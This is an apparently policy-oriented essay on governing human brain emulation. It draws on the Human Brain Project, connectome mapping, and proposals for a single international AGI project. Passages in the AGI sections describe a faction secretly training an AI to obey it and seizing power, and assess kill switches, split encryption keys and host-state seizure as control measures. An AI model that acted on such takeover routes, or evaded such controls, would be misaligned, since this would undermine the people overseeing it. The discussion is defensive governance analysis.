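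In a 2009 talk, Markram proposed simulating all 86 billion neurons of the human brain and promised, "We can do it within 10 years." That December the EU announced a competition for two research awards of about €1 billion each. Markram entered it after serving on the 27-member advisory group that had endorsed it. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, the European Commission wanted to help European industry catch up, and it used a secret jury of 25 experts that included at least one neuroscientist. In January 2013 the Human Brain Project won one of the awards, and a graphene project won the other.

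Rodney Douglas, in whose laboratory Markram had started out, had already argued against the plan at a meeting in Bern in January 2012. "We need variance in neuroscience," he said. Because so little was known about the brain, he wanted as many people as possible working on different ideas, and he feared that one project would take the money. Markram replied that neuroscientists were publishing 60,000 papers a year with no plan for combining them, and that his project offered one. He also promised it would be open to other kinds of model.

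### The revolt of 2014

The HBP started work in October 2013 with 112 institutions. The next year Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of abilities such as memory and attention. A network of 18 laboratories left as a result, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

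On 7 July 2014 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They supported large collective spending on understanding the brain but called the project controversial and divisive. The letter had more than 150 signatures at first and eventually over 800. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*, the signatories criticised the project's "narrow" approach and serious failures of openness and governance, and threatened a boycott. They included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that year.

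The HBP's board responded by setting up a mediation committee of 27 scientists. In March 2015 all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board and therefore how the money was distributed, and that several board members had benefited from their own funding decisions. Markram was also a member of all the advisory boards he reported to.

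The Human Brain Project's mediators considered the plan to simulate a whole human brain too ambitious. They recommended fewer activities with achievable goals, according to Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*. They also wanted the project to develop several complementary models instead of one, bring back cognitive neuroscience, and set aside money for outside researchers.

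The Human Brain Project had 112 institutions, but three people could make decisions that removed a whole approach. Five licensed emulation laboratories would likewise be little more varied than one if a single council funded them all and chose their methods. A single laboratory could support more variety than that if it gave its teams separate budgets that the director could not cut.

The dispute would have been worse if the HBP had been the only project allowed to do such research. The 18 laboratories that left could look for money elsewhere and continue their work, but a team that fell out with the directors of the only lawful emulation laboratory would have to give up human emulation.

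The critics also succeeded because they were numerous, independent and well informed. The Commission's own reviewers, who reported just before the mediators, were much less explicit about governance problems. A secretive emulation laboratory that employed most researchers in its small field would have few such critics.

### What the project delivered

The HBP's board voted to disband the executive committee in February 2015. According to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, a 22-member governing board replaced it, but Zachary Mainen, who had helped organise the protest, doubted that much would change in practice. The project restored cognitive neuroscience and told every group, including Markram's, that it would have to reapply for funding every two years.

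Money was also tight. Research Professional News reported that the mediators saw pressure from reduced EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies' reluctance to become partners. By the end the HBP had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

According to the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions and produced over 3,000 publications. Researchers mapped more than 200 brain areas, six of them previously unknown, in a digital atlas. They also built a map of part of the hippocampus, a memory region, that contains about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. Another group made coarse models of individual patients' brains and began a trial with 356 people to test whether the models could help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures.

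The Human Brain Project's most lasting result may be EBRAINS, a collection of data, software and computing services for brain research. In March 2023, the European Commission rejected a request for €38 million to keep it running, but later granted that sum for work until 2026.

The project's defenders regard EBRAINS as the HBP's purpose. Pipa and colleagues, whom the Commission appointed to assess the project, describe its specific objective as a shared computing infrastructure and judge the results impressive. HBP leaders made the same case in 2016 (Amunts, Ebell and colleagues, in *The Human Brain Project*). The original grant proposal partly supports them, because it aimed first to build an infrastructure and only "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

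But Markram had promised the public far more than an infrastructure, and this probably helped win the money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that the HBP would have received funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director, described how scientists and officials kept repeating and enlarging each other's promises. The founders of an emulation laboratory would also need billions, and would be tempted to overpromise in the same way.

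Markram's explanation was that some neuroscientists were not ready to unite under a single vision. Events after he lost power give this some support, because the reorganised project had the opposite fault of too little unity. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist and HBP member, complained in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Viktor Jirsa, who led the epilepsy work, said the robotics group still had no link to the clinical group. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, thought the project had never chosen a list of reasonable questions to answer. Spreading the money more widely protected different approaches but did not combine them into a model of the brain.

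Nobody has simulated a human brain, so the HBP's failure to do so does not show that several independent projects would have succeeded. The Graphene Flagship, the other winner of the 2013 award, worked through a loosely coordinated network in 23 countries and avoided controversy. But it was developing uses for a material that scientists already knew how to make, so its success may be due as much to an easier problem as to better management.

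The American BRAIN Initiative, announced in April 2013, is a closer comparison. It too met with scepticism at first. Its managers paused, appointed 15 leading brain scientists and spent a year letting researchers shape the programme in public workshops. Many teams then competed for grants to invent better tools for recording and stimulating neurons. The initiative helped fund a project that mapped a piece of mouse cortex.

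### Mapping a fly and a piece of mouse cortex

The fly map, called FlyWire, began in one laboratory. Davi Bock's group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia cut up the brain of one female fly and took 21 million images of it, a figure from The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Teams at Princeton University led by Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung traced the neurons with software and put the result on a website where people elsewhere could correct one shared copy. Several hundred people took part, including volunteers with no training in neuroscience, and the consortium published the finished map in October 2024.

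The corrections took about 33 person-years. Ten full-time employees could have done that in a little over three years, so FlyWire did not strictly need so many laboratories. But its openness let specialists check and label the kinds of neuron they already knew. Janelia and its partners also succeeded with a more centralised approach for the later map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*).

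The mouse map came from the MICrONS project, which began in 2016 with money from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. The Allen Institute in Seattle then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same mouse's visual cortex, and Princeton traced the cells. More than 150 scientists worked on the project, according to Lab Manager, and they published the main results in April 2025.

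| | FlyWire | MICrONS |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the map | About 140,000 neurons, over 50 million synapses | Over 200,000 cells of all kinds, about 500 million synapses |
| Imaging | One laboratory | One institute |
| Tracing software | Mainly Princeton | Mainly Princeton |
| Correcting the map | Several hundred people in many places | Several institutions, for a small share of the neurons |
| Analysis and models | Many independent teams | Many independent teams |

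In both projects, one group did the imaging because the images had to match and the equipment was scarce. Many groups could analyse the map because copying data costs very little. They could also disagree about it, and their analyses have produced rival models.

For example, scientists have modelled the mouse's visual cortex in two different ways. According to Schons, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a network of about 52,000 neurons in 2020 and based its settings on measurements of real cells. Andreas Tolias, one of the leaders of MICrONS, instead trained an AI model on the recordings until it could predict how the neurons would respond to new videos. He calls this a "digital twin", according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The first model shows which biological mechanisms could produce the activity and the second sets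 a demanding standard for predicting it, though in 2020 either team could have argued that the other was wasting money.

An emulation laboratory could divide its work as FlyWire did only while it studied animals. FlyWire's organisers could give strangers access to the whole fly brain because nobody would suffer if someone ran a copy. With a human brain, every independent modelling team would need something close to the complete emulation file, and a thief could steal it from any of them.

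### Two new projects in 2026

The US National Science Foundation is now paying for a shared facility that would let far more scientists use the kind of microscopes used for FlyWire. The University of Vermont's *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology* announced the five-year project in September 2026. Bock, who has moved to Vermont, is in charge. According to UC San Diego, about $15.7 million will pay for instruments and staff in Vermont. The other $3.3 million will pay for imaging and computing in San Diego, where specialists will help prepare samples and process the data.

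Bock wants to image many smaller samples for researchers who lack the equipment, rather than make another record-breaking map. The microscopes will be in one place, and users across the country will supply the questions, which could range from how learning changes a mouse's brain to how a shark's eye works.

A treaty that confined large-scale animal mapping to a few declared sites could build on this arrangement. Scientists would probably resist giving up their own microscopes, but most of them don't have one of this kind, and a shared facility would widen their access. The treaty would have to keep the facility's managers from deciding which theories deserved microscope time, or they could gain the same kind of control over research that the HBP's three-person committee had.

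The second project resembles the early HBP more closely. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build one integrated model of the human brain. Researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford has not disclosed how much.

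Volunteers will watch, listen, remember and describe things during the scans. The team will use a powerful MRI machine to locate activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors to time it to the millisecond. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, so neither method can show single neurons. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that a model matching both kinds of recording and people's behaviour could rival recordings made with electrodes inside the brain. Nobody has shown this, and The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is useful or feasible.

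Stanford has avoided some of the HBP's mistakes. Its team plans to test the model against simpler ones and against data from other groups, and to release its data and software to researchers. If the idea fails, the donors will lose their money, but funding for other brain scientists will not be affected.

The Stanford model would not be an emulation, because it would not reproduce any particular person's wiring. Under a halt, negotiators would have to decide whether to treat it as brain research or as an advanced AI trained on brain data. If they gave the single laboratory control of all human brain modelling, its directors could reject projects like Stanford's before anyone had tested them.

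### When several methods are worth more than one

The case for diversity depends on how uncertain the science is. Suppose modellers cannot agree whether an emulation needs the proteins at each synapse, the chemicals that drift between cells, or only the wiring, and any one method has a 20% chance of including everything that matters. If five methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

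Splitting a fixed budget would make each method less likely to work. The table shows how far each method's chance of success could fall before a single well-funded method became the better choice.

| | Chance for each method | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| One method with all the money | 20% | 20% |
| Five methods, unharmed by splitting | 20% | 67% |
| Five methods, each half as likely to work | 10% | 41% |
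| Five methods, each much less likely to work | 4.4% | 20% |

A single method would be preferable only if splitting the effort cut each method's chance of success by more than three-quarters. Such a large drop is unlikely for modelling, which needs clever people and moderate computing power, but quite likely for scanning, since a plant one-fifth the size may never finish scanning a brain.

The calculation also depends on the methods being truly different. Five laboratories that all ignored proteins would fail together if proteins mattered. It also depends on someone being able to recognise the successful method. Modellers can compare their predictions on ZAPBench, a public test based on recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish. No such test exists for a person, and Schons considers it unclear how accurate an emulation must be to preserve someone's identity. Comparing rival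 human emulations might therefore show that at least one was wrong without showing which.

Once a method has been proved, trying others adds little to the chance of success. If the first has a 95% chance of working, a hundred alternatives can add at most five percentage points. Speed then matters more. In a single plant, the sceptics' 16,000 microscopes would scan one human brain in a year. Divided equally among five plants that each scanned a different brain, they would take five years to finish the first one. After five years, both arrangements would have produced five scans, but the single plant would have finished its first scan four years earlier. It would also need only one set of procedures for preparing tissue.

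This is a strong argument for large plants with common methods, but a weaker one for a single plant. The Human Genome Project used a well-tested way of reading DNA and still divided the work among about 20 centres in six countries. Five scanning plants could also share the blocks of one brain and finish scanning it in about a year, if they kept their images consistent.

The International Brain Laboratory, founded by about 20 neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, has shown that separate laboratories can work to a common standard. Its members train mice on the same task with the same equipment and software, so they can combine their recordings. One member called it "one large virtual lab" in Physics Today's *Neuroscientists network to study the whole brain* (2018). In 2025 they published recordings of more than 600,000 neurons from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. But standardisation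 took much effort, because details such as feeding times differ between laboratories and often go unrecorded.

### Whether emulation needs an industrial plant now

Some neuroscientists would reply that small laboratories have had enough time to prove their approach. Michael Häusser, one of the founders of the International Brain Laboratory, complained in 2018 that much of the field still worked in an "artisanal, cottage-industry" way, with equipment and methods too varied for researchers to combine their results. Schons estimates that mapping a mouse brain's wiring currently costs more than $1,000 per neuron, or over $70 billion for the whole brain. A small laboratory will not reduce that cost a hundredfold, but an engineering organisation might.

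Small samples also leave out information that modellers need. Many of the synapses in a cubic millimetre of cortex belong to neurons elsewhere in the brain, so the MICrONS map shows where their signals arrive but not where they began, and modellers have to guess the rest. They cannot test whether their methods work for a whole mammalian brain until someone maps one, and small groups working separately may never do so.

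These are good reasons to build a large plant for mice soon, but they do not justify building one for humans or putting a single organisation in charge of modelling. Scientists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. The open-source OpenWorm project and a later Chinese team have both built models of the worm, but the models' behaviour is still limited and often inaccurate. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so neither team needed a large plant. They lacked knowledge of how the cells behave, and that gap would remain after a plant had scanned a human brain.

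A large plant might even delay that knowledge. Once governments had spent billions on microscopes designed to show wiring, the directors would have reason to favour theories in which wiring was enough. A critic who thought the method missed an essential protein would be telling them their plant was obsolete. Members could reduce this danger by funding modelling separately, under managers who did not answer to the plant's directors, and by reserving part of that money for work that challenged the plant's methods.

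States could begin by building shared facilities for imaging animal brains and let anyone attempt the modelling. They might authorise human scanning only after at least two independent teams could predict something a mouse had learned from its preserved brain alone, using mice they had never studied. This test would be hard, perhaps too hard to pass for many years, but passing it would show that a scan captures memories as well as the general wiring of the species.

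Scientists would still disagree about some questions about humans that mouse studies could not settle, such as whether an emulated person's sense of self was intact. A single laboratory could let outside teams submit software for its staff to run on the protected files, and send back only the results. Each team could then test its own theory without holding a copy of anyone's brain. But finding faults in a model is much harder without seeing the data, and the staff would have to check both the software and the results for hidden attempts to extract the file. Outside teams would probably be useful for checking a finished emulation but less useful for inventing a new way to build one, so the laboratory would still need rival teams of its own, like those at CERN, with direct access to the data.

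## Proposals for a single international AI project

Under some proposals for advanced AI, governments would set up one shared project and forbid everyone else to do the same work, a ban that none of the brain projects above tried to impose on its rivals. No government has adopted such a plan, but the debate about it is the closest parallel to the choice between one emulation laboratory and several.

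### MAGIC and its ban on everyone else

The strictest plan comes from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train AI models above a proposed limit of 10^24 computing operations. Member countries would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs. Members would also track AI chips and stop selling them to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

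An emulation treaty could not simply borrow this limit, because a human emulation is copied from a brain and might involve very little training.

Researchers at MAGIC would start with AI about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and try to prove it safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. An emulation laboratory could similarly wait to enhance an emulated person's intelligence until unaltered emulations had stayed stable for years.

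The facility would have no internet connection. Staff would see only the information they needed for their own work, accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for leaks and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers, as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets. It is a poor example, because at least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos during the war.

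Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban or what laws would enforce it. It also contains no voting rules and no plan for what happens if the host country takes over the building. They offer as one precedent the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that treaty did not give one organisation the sole right to make the replacements.

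A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), also gives MAGIC the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. MAGIC would then both do the research and police its would-be rivals, which would give it a reason to treat a competitor's harmless work as dangerous, and nobody would police MAGIC itself.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, although this would be harder to secure. Even the strictest plan for AI could therefore resemble the licensed design for emulation, as long as it kept its ban on outsiders.

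### The case against one Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) was published by Forethought, a group that studies how very capable AI might change the world. It examines the narrower question of what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their AI developers into one project while China kept its own.

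A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow the companies down even without a merger. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead, giving the United States time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas might slow a merged project. China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made. An American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to defend a pause.

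Much of this would not apply to an emulation laboratory that all the main powers had joined. If only one bloc founded it, the countries left out would have the same reasons as China to speed up.

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money to spend on each and closer help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target. A thief who broke in could take the best work of the whole West, so foreign governments might attack with more skill and persistence, and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. Every extra employee or building is also another way in, so a very large project could have more ways in than the companies it replaced.

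They conclude that merging would probably do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill for a serious attack and would have the strongest motive. A single emulation laboratory would face the same problem, because every spy agency would know from its founding treaty where to look. It would have more time to prepare than an AI project, since decades might pass before it held a finished emulation.

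Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. With no rival projects, few outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing or a reason to expose it. Nothing would force the project to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have to use weaker AI. The project would also become closer to the government, because a president can pay attention to one project more easily than to five. In the worst case, a small group might secretly train the AI to obey them and then use it to seize power.

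The founders could write checks and balances into the project's rules. Hadshar and Davidson doubt these would last, because a project that became powerful enough could ignore them. Competition is harder to remove, because a company cannot simply abolish its rivals.

Their best guess is that merging is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain. They would change their minds if separate projects turned out to be impossible to secure, or if regulation could not restrain racing. The answer also depends on which disaster seems more likely. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks that danger is much greater could accept their whole analysis and still prefer one project.

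An emulation laboratory would concentrate power more slowly than an AI project. By the sceptics' figures, an hour of an emulation's thinking would cost at least $8,000, so a faction that captured the laboratory could not supply the economy with large numbers of cheap workers. It could still copy a loyal general or weapons designer. Losing outside experts would do more harm than in AI, because the emulation field is so small.

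Hadshar and Davidson also reject the argument that AI development will end up in one project anyway. Rising costs push towards fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. Emulation might not earn that much. If emulations earned less than they cost, governments might be willing to pay for only one laboratory, and exclusivity would have little effect until costs fell.

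They think how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one or several, and they sketch two ways to combine the approaches. A central project could train and test the basic models, then let many companies adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. For emulation, the equivalents would be one scanning plant that supplied several licensed computer centres, or several complete laboratories that needed joint approval for each new person they scanned.

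### The weakest project and the extra chances of disaster

Supporters of a single project reply that when there are several projects, a thief needs to break into only one and will choose the least secure. If five companies have similar models, strong defences at four of them make little difference. Urenco's experience supports this. Khan took German centrifuge designs from a Dutch subcontractor, so tighter security in Germany could not have stopped him.

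Hadshar and Davidson answer that the American government could hold every company to the same high security standard, or provide the security itself. This is plausible when one government can inspect and punish all the companies. But licensed emulation laboratories might be in five countries, and each government would be tempted to overlook faults in its own. Concern about security is therefore a stronger argument against licensing emulation across borders than against having several American AI companies.

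But five emulation laboratories could each keep the files of different people, so a thief who robbed one would get only that laboratory's share. The treaty would have to forbid the laboratories to exchange files. They would still use similar methods, which a thief could learn from any of them.

The other main reply is that each additional project gives someone another chance to cause a disaster. Suppose five directors each decide independently whether an emulation is ready for an increase in intelligence, and each has one chance in ten of wrongly saying yes. The least cautious director would in effect decide for everyone, so the chance of a wrong approval is the chance that at least one director makes the mistake, which is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

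This is a good argument for taking the decision away from individual directors, but a weaker one for having a single laboratory, because a central committee could make such decisions for all five. The committee could also ask scientists at the other four laboratories to look for mistakes before it approved anything, which it could not do if there were only one lawful laboratory.

### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

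The philosopher William MacAskill covered votes and safeguards in much more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. His model is Intelsat, the organisation through which countries built a shared satellite network starting in the 1960s. He tentatively favours such a project but expects many of his details to be wrong. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that has no serious competitor and that no single country can use to become a dictatorship.

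The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. China could join later as an ordinary member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

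Members would buy shares, and countries' votes would depend on how many they held.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and to companies | 23% |

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing it or enforcing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill also proposes that two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) must agree to these decisions, but his draft treaty omits this requirement.

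If China bought 15% of the shares, it and the United States would together hold 67% of the votes. Because of the omission, they could then release a model under the draft treaty even if every other founder objected. The United States might even reach two-thirds by itself. Companies could buy shares but could not vote, so if they bought 22% and those shares were left out of the count, the American 52% would be exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78%. An emulation treaty with weighted votes would need to count founders as well as shares.

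Even the fuller rule would let the United States block any penalty against itself, because all the other members together could reach at most 48% of the vote. Baruch proposed removing the veto in 1946 to solve the same problem. An emulation treaty could instead bar a member from voting on its own case, though a host that expected to be accused might refuse to sign.

The draft treaty is also less exclusive than MAGIC. It would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, if the project approved and could verify that the model could not automate much AI research. The treaty would thus combine one dominant project with a licensing system. For emulation, a central laboratory might do all the work on human brains itself and license others to scan monkey brains.

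MacAskill would make the arrangement temporary, to be replaced by a permanent one within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. This would let members correct mistakes. But by then the country with most of the computers and votes might have much more bargaining power, and its partners could lose protections they had won at the start.

### Which safeguards would bind the host

MacAskill proposes three physical safeguards against the United States taking over. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and divide them so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founders agreed.

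Votes would not stop a host whose soldiers had taken the building, so members would have to rely on these safeguards.

Placing half the computers abroad helps only if the host needs more than half of them. It may need that many to train the largest AI models. But running one emulation would take about 20,000 chips on the sceptics' central estimate, and half of a large project's computers would be many times that. For the division to help with emulation, members would have to leave the host with fewer chips than one emulation needs.

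A kill switch works better if the computers run only while fresh permission keeps arriving from abroad, because cutting the cable then stops them. If they run until an order to stop arrives, the host can cut the cable to block the order. Even with the permission design, engineers with physical control of the machines might remove the permission check within weeks, because today's chips would not withstand tampering by a capable state for long. A kill switch also does not delete or move the emulation file.

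At an emulation laboratory, the switch would stop a person in the middle of a thought, though staff could restart the emulation from a saved copy. A government might also threaten to use the switch to get its way in an unrelated dispute. Requiring two or three governments to act together would make such threats harder, but it would also slow the response if someone actually seized the laboratory.

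Dividing a key is an established technique. It takes two points to determine a straight line and six to determine a curve described by a fifth-degree equation. The project could make the key the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and give each of the nine founders a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders could then work out the curve and find the key. With the right kind of arithmetic, five founders together would learn nothing about it.

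This is the best of the three safeguards, because the host cannot seize what is stored in other countries. A host with one point would need five other governments to help it. But the method protects only files that nobody is using. Chips normally have to decrypt an emulation to run it, so a usable copy exists in the computer hall while it runs, and the host could send in soldiers then. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory, but a government that held the machines might defeat that too. The laboratory would be safer if it ran few emulations at a time and kept the rest encrypted.

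MacAskill's rule would also let six governments unlock a file without asking anyone else. That might be acceptable for an AI model, but an emulated person should have some say. The laboratory could split the key in two, give one half to a trustee the person had chosen, and divide the other half among the founders. Governments would then need the trustee to run the person, but if the trustee's half were lost, nobody could ever run the file again.

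Economic pressure would work more slowly. MacAskill notes that countries in the chip industry could threaten to stop supplying the United States with essential equipment. But a host that already had enough chips to run its stolen emulations might not be affected for years.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments paid much more attention to controlling AI in the autumn of 2026, but none of their main initiatives would give one project exclusive rights.

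On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

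Such an institution would oversee many developers, so it would be closer to a licensing system than to a single laboratory. The original signatories included four of MacAskill's nine founders (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands) but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for a global framework with independent oversight, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* reports.

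Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments gave the dialogue the modest purpose of exchanging views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

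The September agreement does not provide for a shared laboratory, inspections or limits on development. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. States that wanted a similar channel for emulation could avoid this uncertainty by listing the incidents in the treaty, starting with any suspected copying of a file.

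The only new laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit doing open research that would pay off too slowly for investors and needs too much computing for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

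The initiative will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip company AMD, have committed an initial €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, or about 11,400 processors running day and night. On the sceptics' central estimate, that many H100-class chips could run one human emulation for about seven months of each year.

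This laboratory is close to what many people mean by a "CERN for AI", a shared public institution that publishes its science. Like CERN, it will have no power to stop anyone else.

| | Who takes part | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (proposal) | Any country that accepts the ban | Yes, above a set amount of computing |
| Intelsat for AGI (proposal) | Nine founders, with others invited | Yes, unless the project approves outside work |
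| Institution suggested in the leaders' call | UN members | None proposed |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | None |
| European Future AI Initiative | Seven countries and the European Commission | None |

These positions are weak evidence of what governments would accept for emulation under a halt, because many of them would have to change before a halt could exist. The European laboratory may be better evidence. Its founders include close American allies, yet they are paying for their own laboratory partly to strengthen what they call Europe's technological sovereignty. President Macron told the UN in September that every region should have its own computing power and AI models. Governments that think this way about emulation would probably accept common rules and inspectors more readily than a single laboratory in another country.

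## Theft and seizure of a human emulation

An AI project most needs to guard the file that holds the weights of its best model, and an emulation laboratory would also have a file to guard. Nobody can copy uranium, and a thief who takes a virus needs a laboratory to grow more, but someone who copies an emulation can make a thousand more copies for the price of the disks.

If an emulation has a mind, each copy is also a person. Whoever holds the file could threaten that person, make them work or switch them off, and do the same to several copies at once. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who studies the ethics of emulation, has pointed out that other people could copy, erase or edit an emulation, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* The article adds that, without preparation, society might regard an emulated human as a non-entity.

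The legal status of emulations would affect their security. If they were legally data, selling a copy would be theft of a trade secret. A treaty could instead require members to punish the sale as kidnapping. The treaty would also need rules for recovered copies, because destroying one, unlike destroying a vial of smallpox, might mean killing someone.

### How much a thief would have to carry

Few thieves could steal the raw images of a human brain. At a resolution of 18 nanometres, they would take up about 206 exabytes, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), and the hard disks to store them would have cost about $2.3 billion in 2023.

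The emulation file is tens of thousands of times smaller, because it keeps only what modellers need to know about each connection. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical paper that estimates the cost of emulation, allows 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, which is enough to record the neurons each synapse joins, its type, its strength and its position. This adds up to about 2 petabytes. An emulation that can learn must also store traces of recent activity at each synapse, which brings the paper's total to between 3 and 5 petabytes.

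Seagate now ships hard drives that hold up to 44 terabytes. The table shows how many of them a thief would need.

| | Size | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 206 exabytes | about 4.7 million |
| Compressed images | 10 exabytes | about 227,000 |
| Emulation file | 3 to 5 petabytes | 69 to 114 |
| Software and rules for how neurons change | Probably under a terabyte | 1 |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing a human connectome would take between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression, and two or three times as much with backups. They expect early projects to keep a lot of raw detail because nobody yet knows which details matter. The first emulations might therefore be too large to steal, but theft could become easier as researchers learn what they can leave out. Each backup would also need to be guarded.

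A thief could send the file over a network instead.

| Speed of link | 3 petabytes | 5 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 9 months | 15 months |
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 days | 46 days |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.8 days | 4.6 days |
| 1,000 gigabits a second | 7 hours | 11 hours |

A laboratory could protect itself by keeping its outgoing connection slow. Ten megabits a second is enough for reports and conversation, but at that speed even the smaller file would take 76 years to send. The limit would not protect the rules for how neurons change, which might be small enough to send in an afternoon.

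Thieves might also take only part of a file. The sceptics suggest that operators could delete the weakest 50% to 90% of synapses, which would shrink the file to between a half and a tenth of its size. Nobody has tested what this would do to an emulated person, and a thief might be more willing to try it than a laboratory responsible for that person's care.

### A lone insider and a host state

An employee taking 114 drives out of the building would have to carry about 80 kilograms. Each drive would take nearly two days to fill at 300 megabytes a second. The employee would also have to copy a saved version, because a running emulation changes constantly and pieces copied on different days would not fit together. Breaking into one machine running the emulation would yield only a fragment. If the file were spread over 20,000 chips, each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons, far fewer than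 a mouse has.

Searches at the door, locked disk ports and a slow outgoing connection would work well against a thief acting alone. The theft would be much easier with help from a colleague in charge of backups, so the laboratory should require several people to approve each copy.

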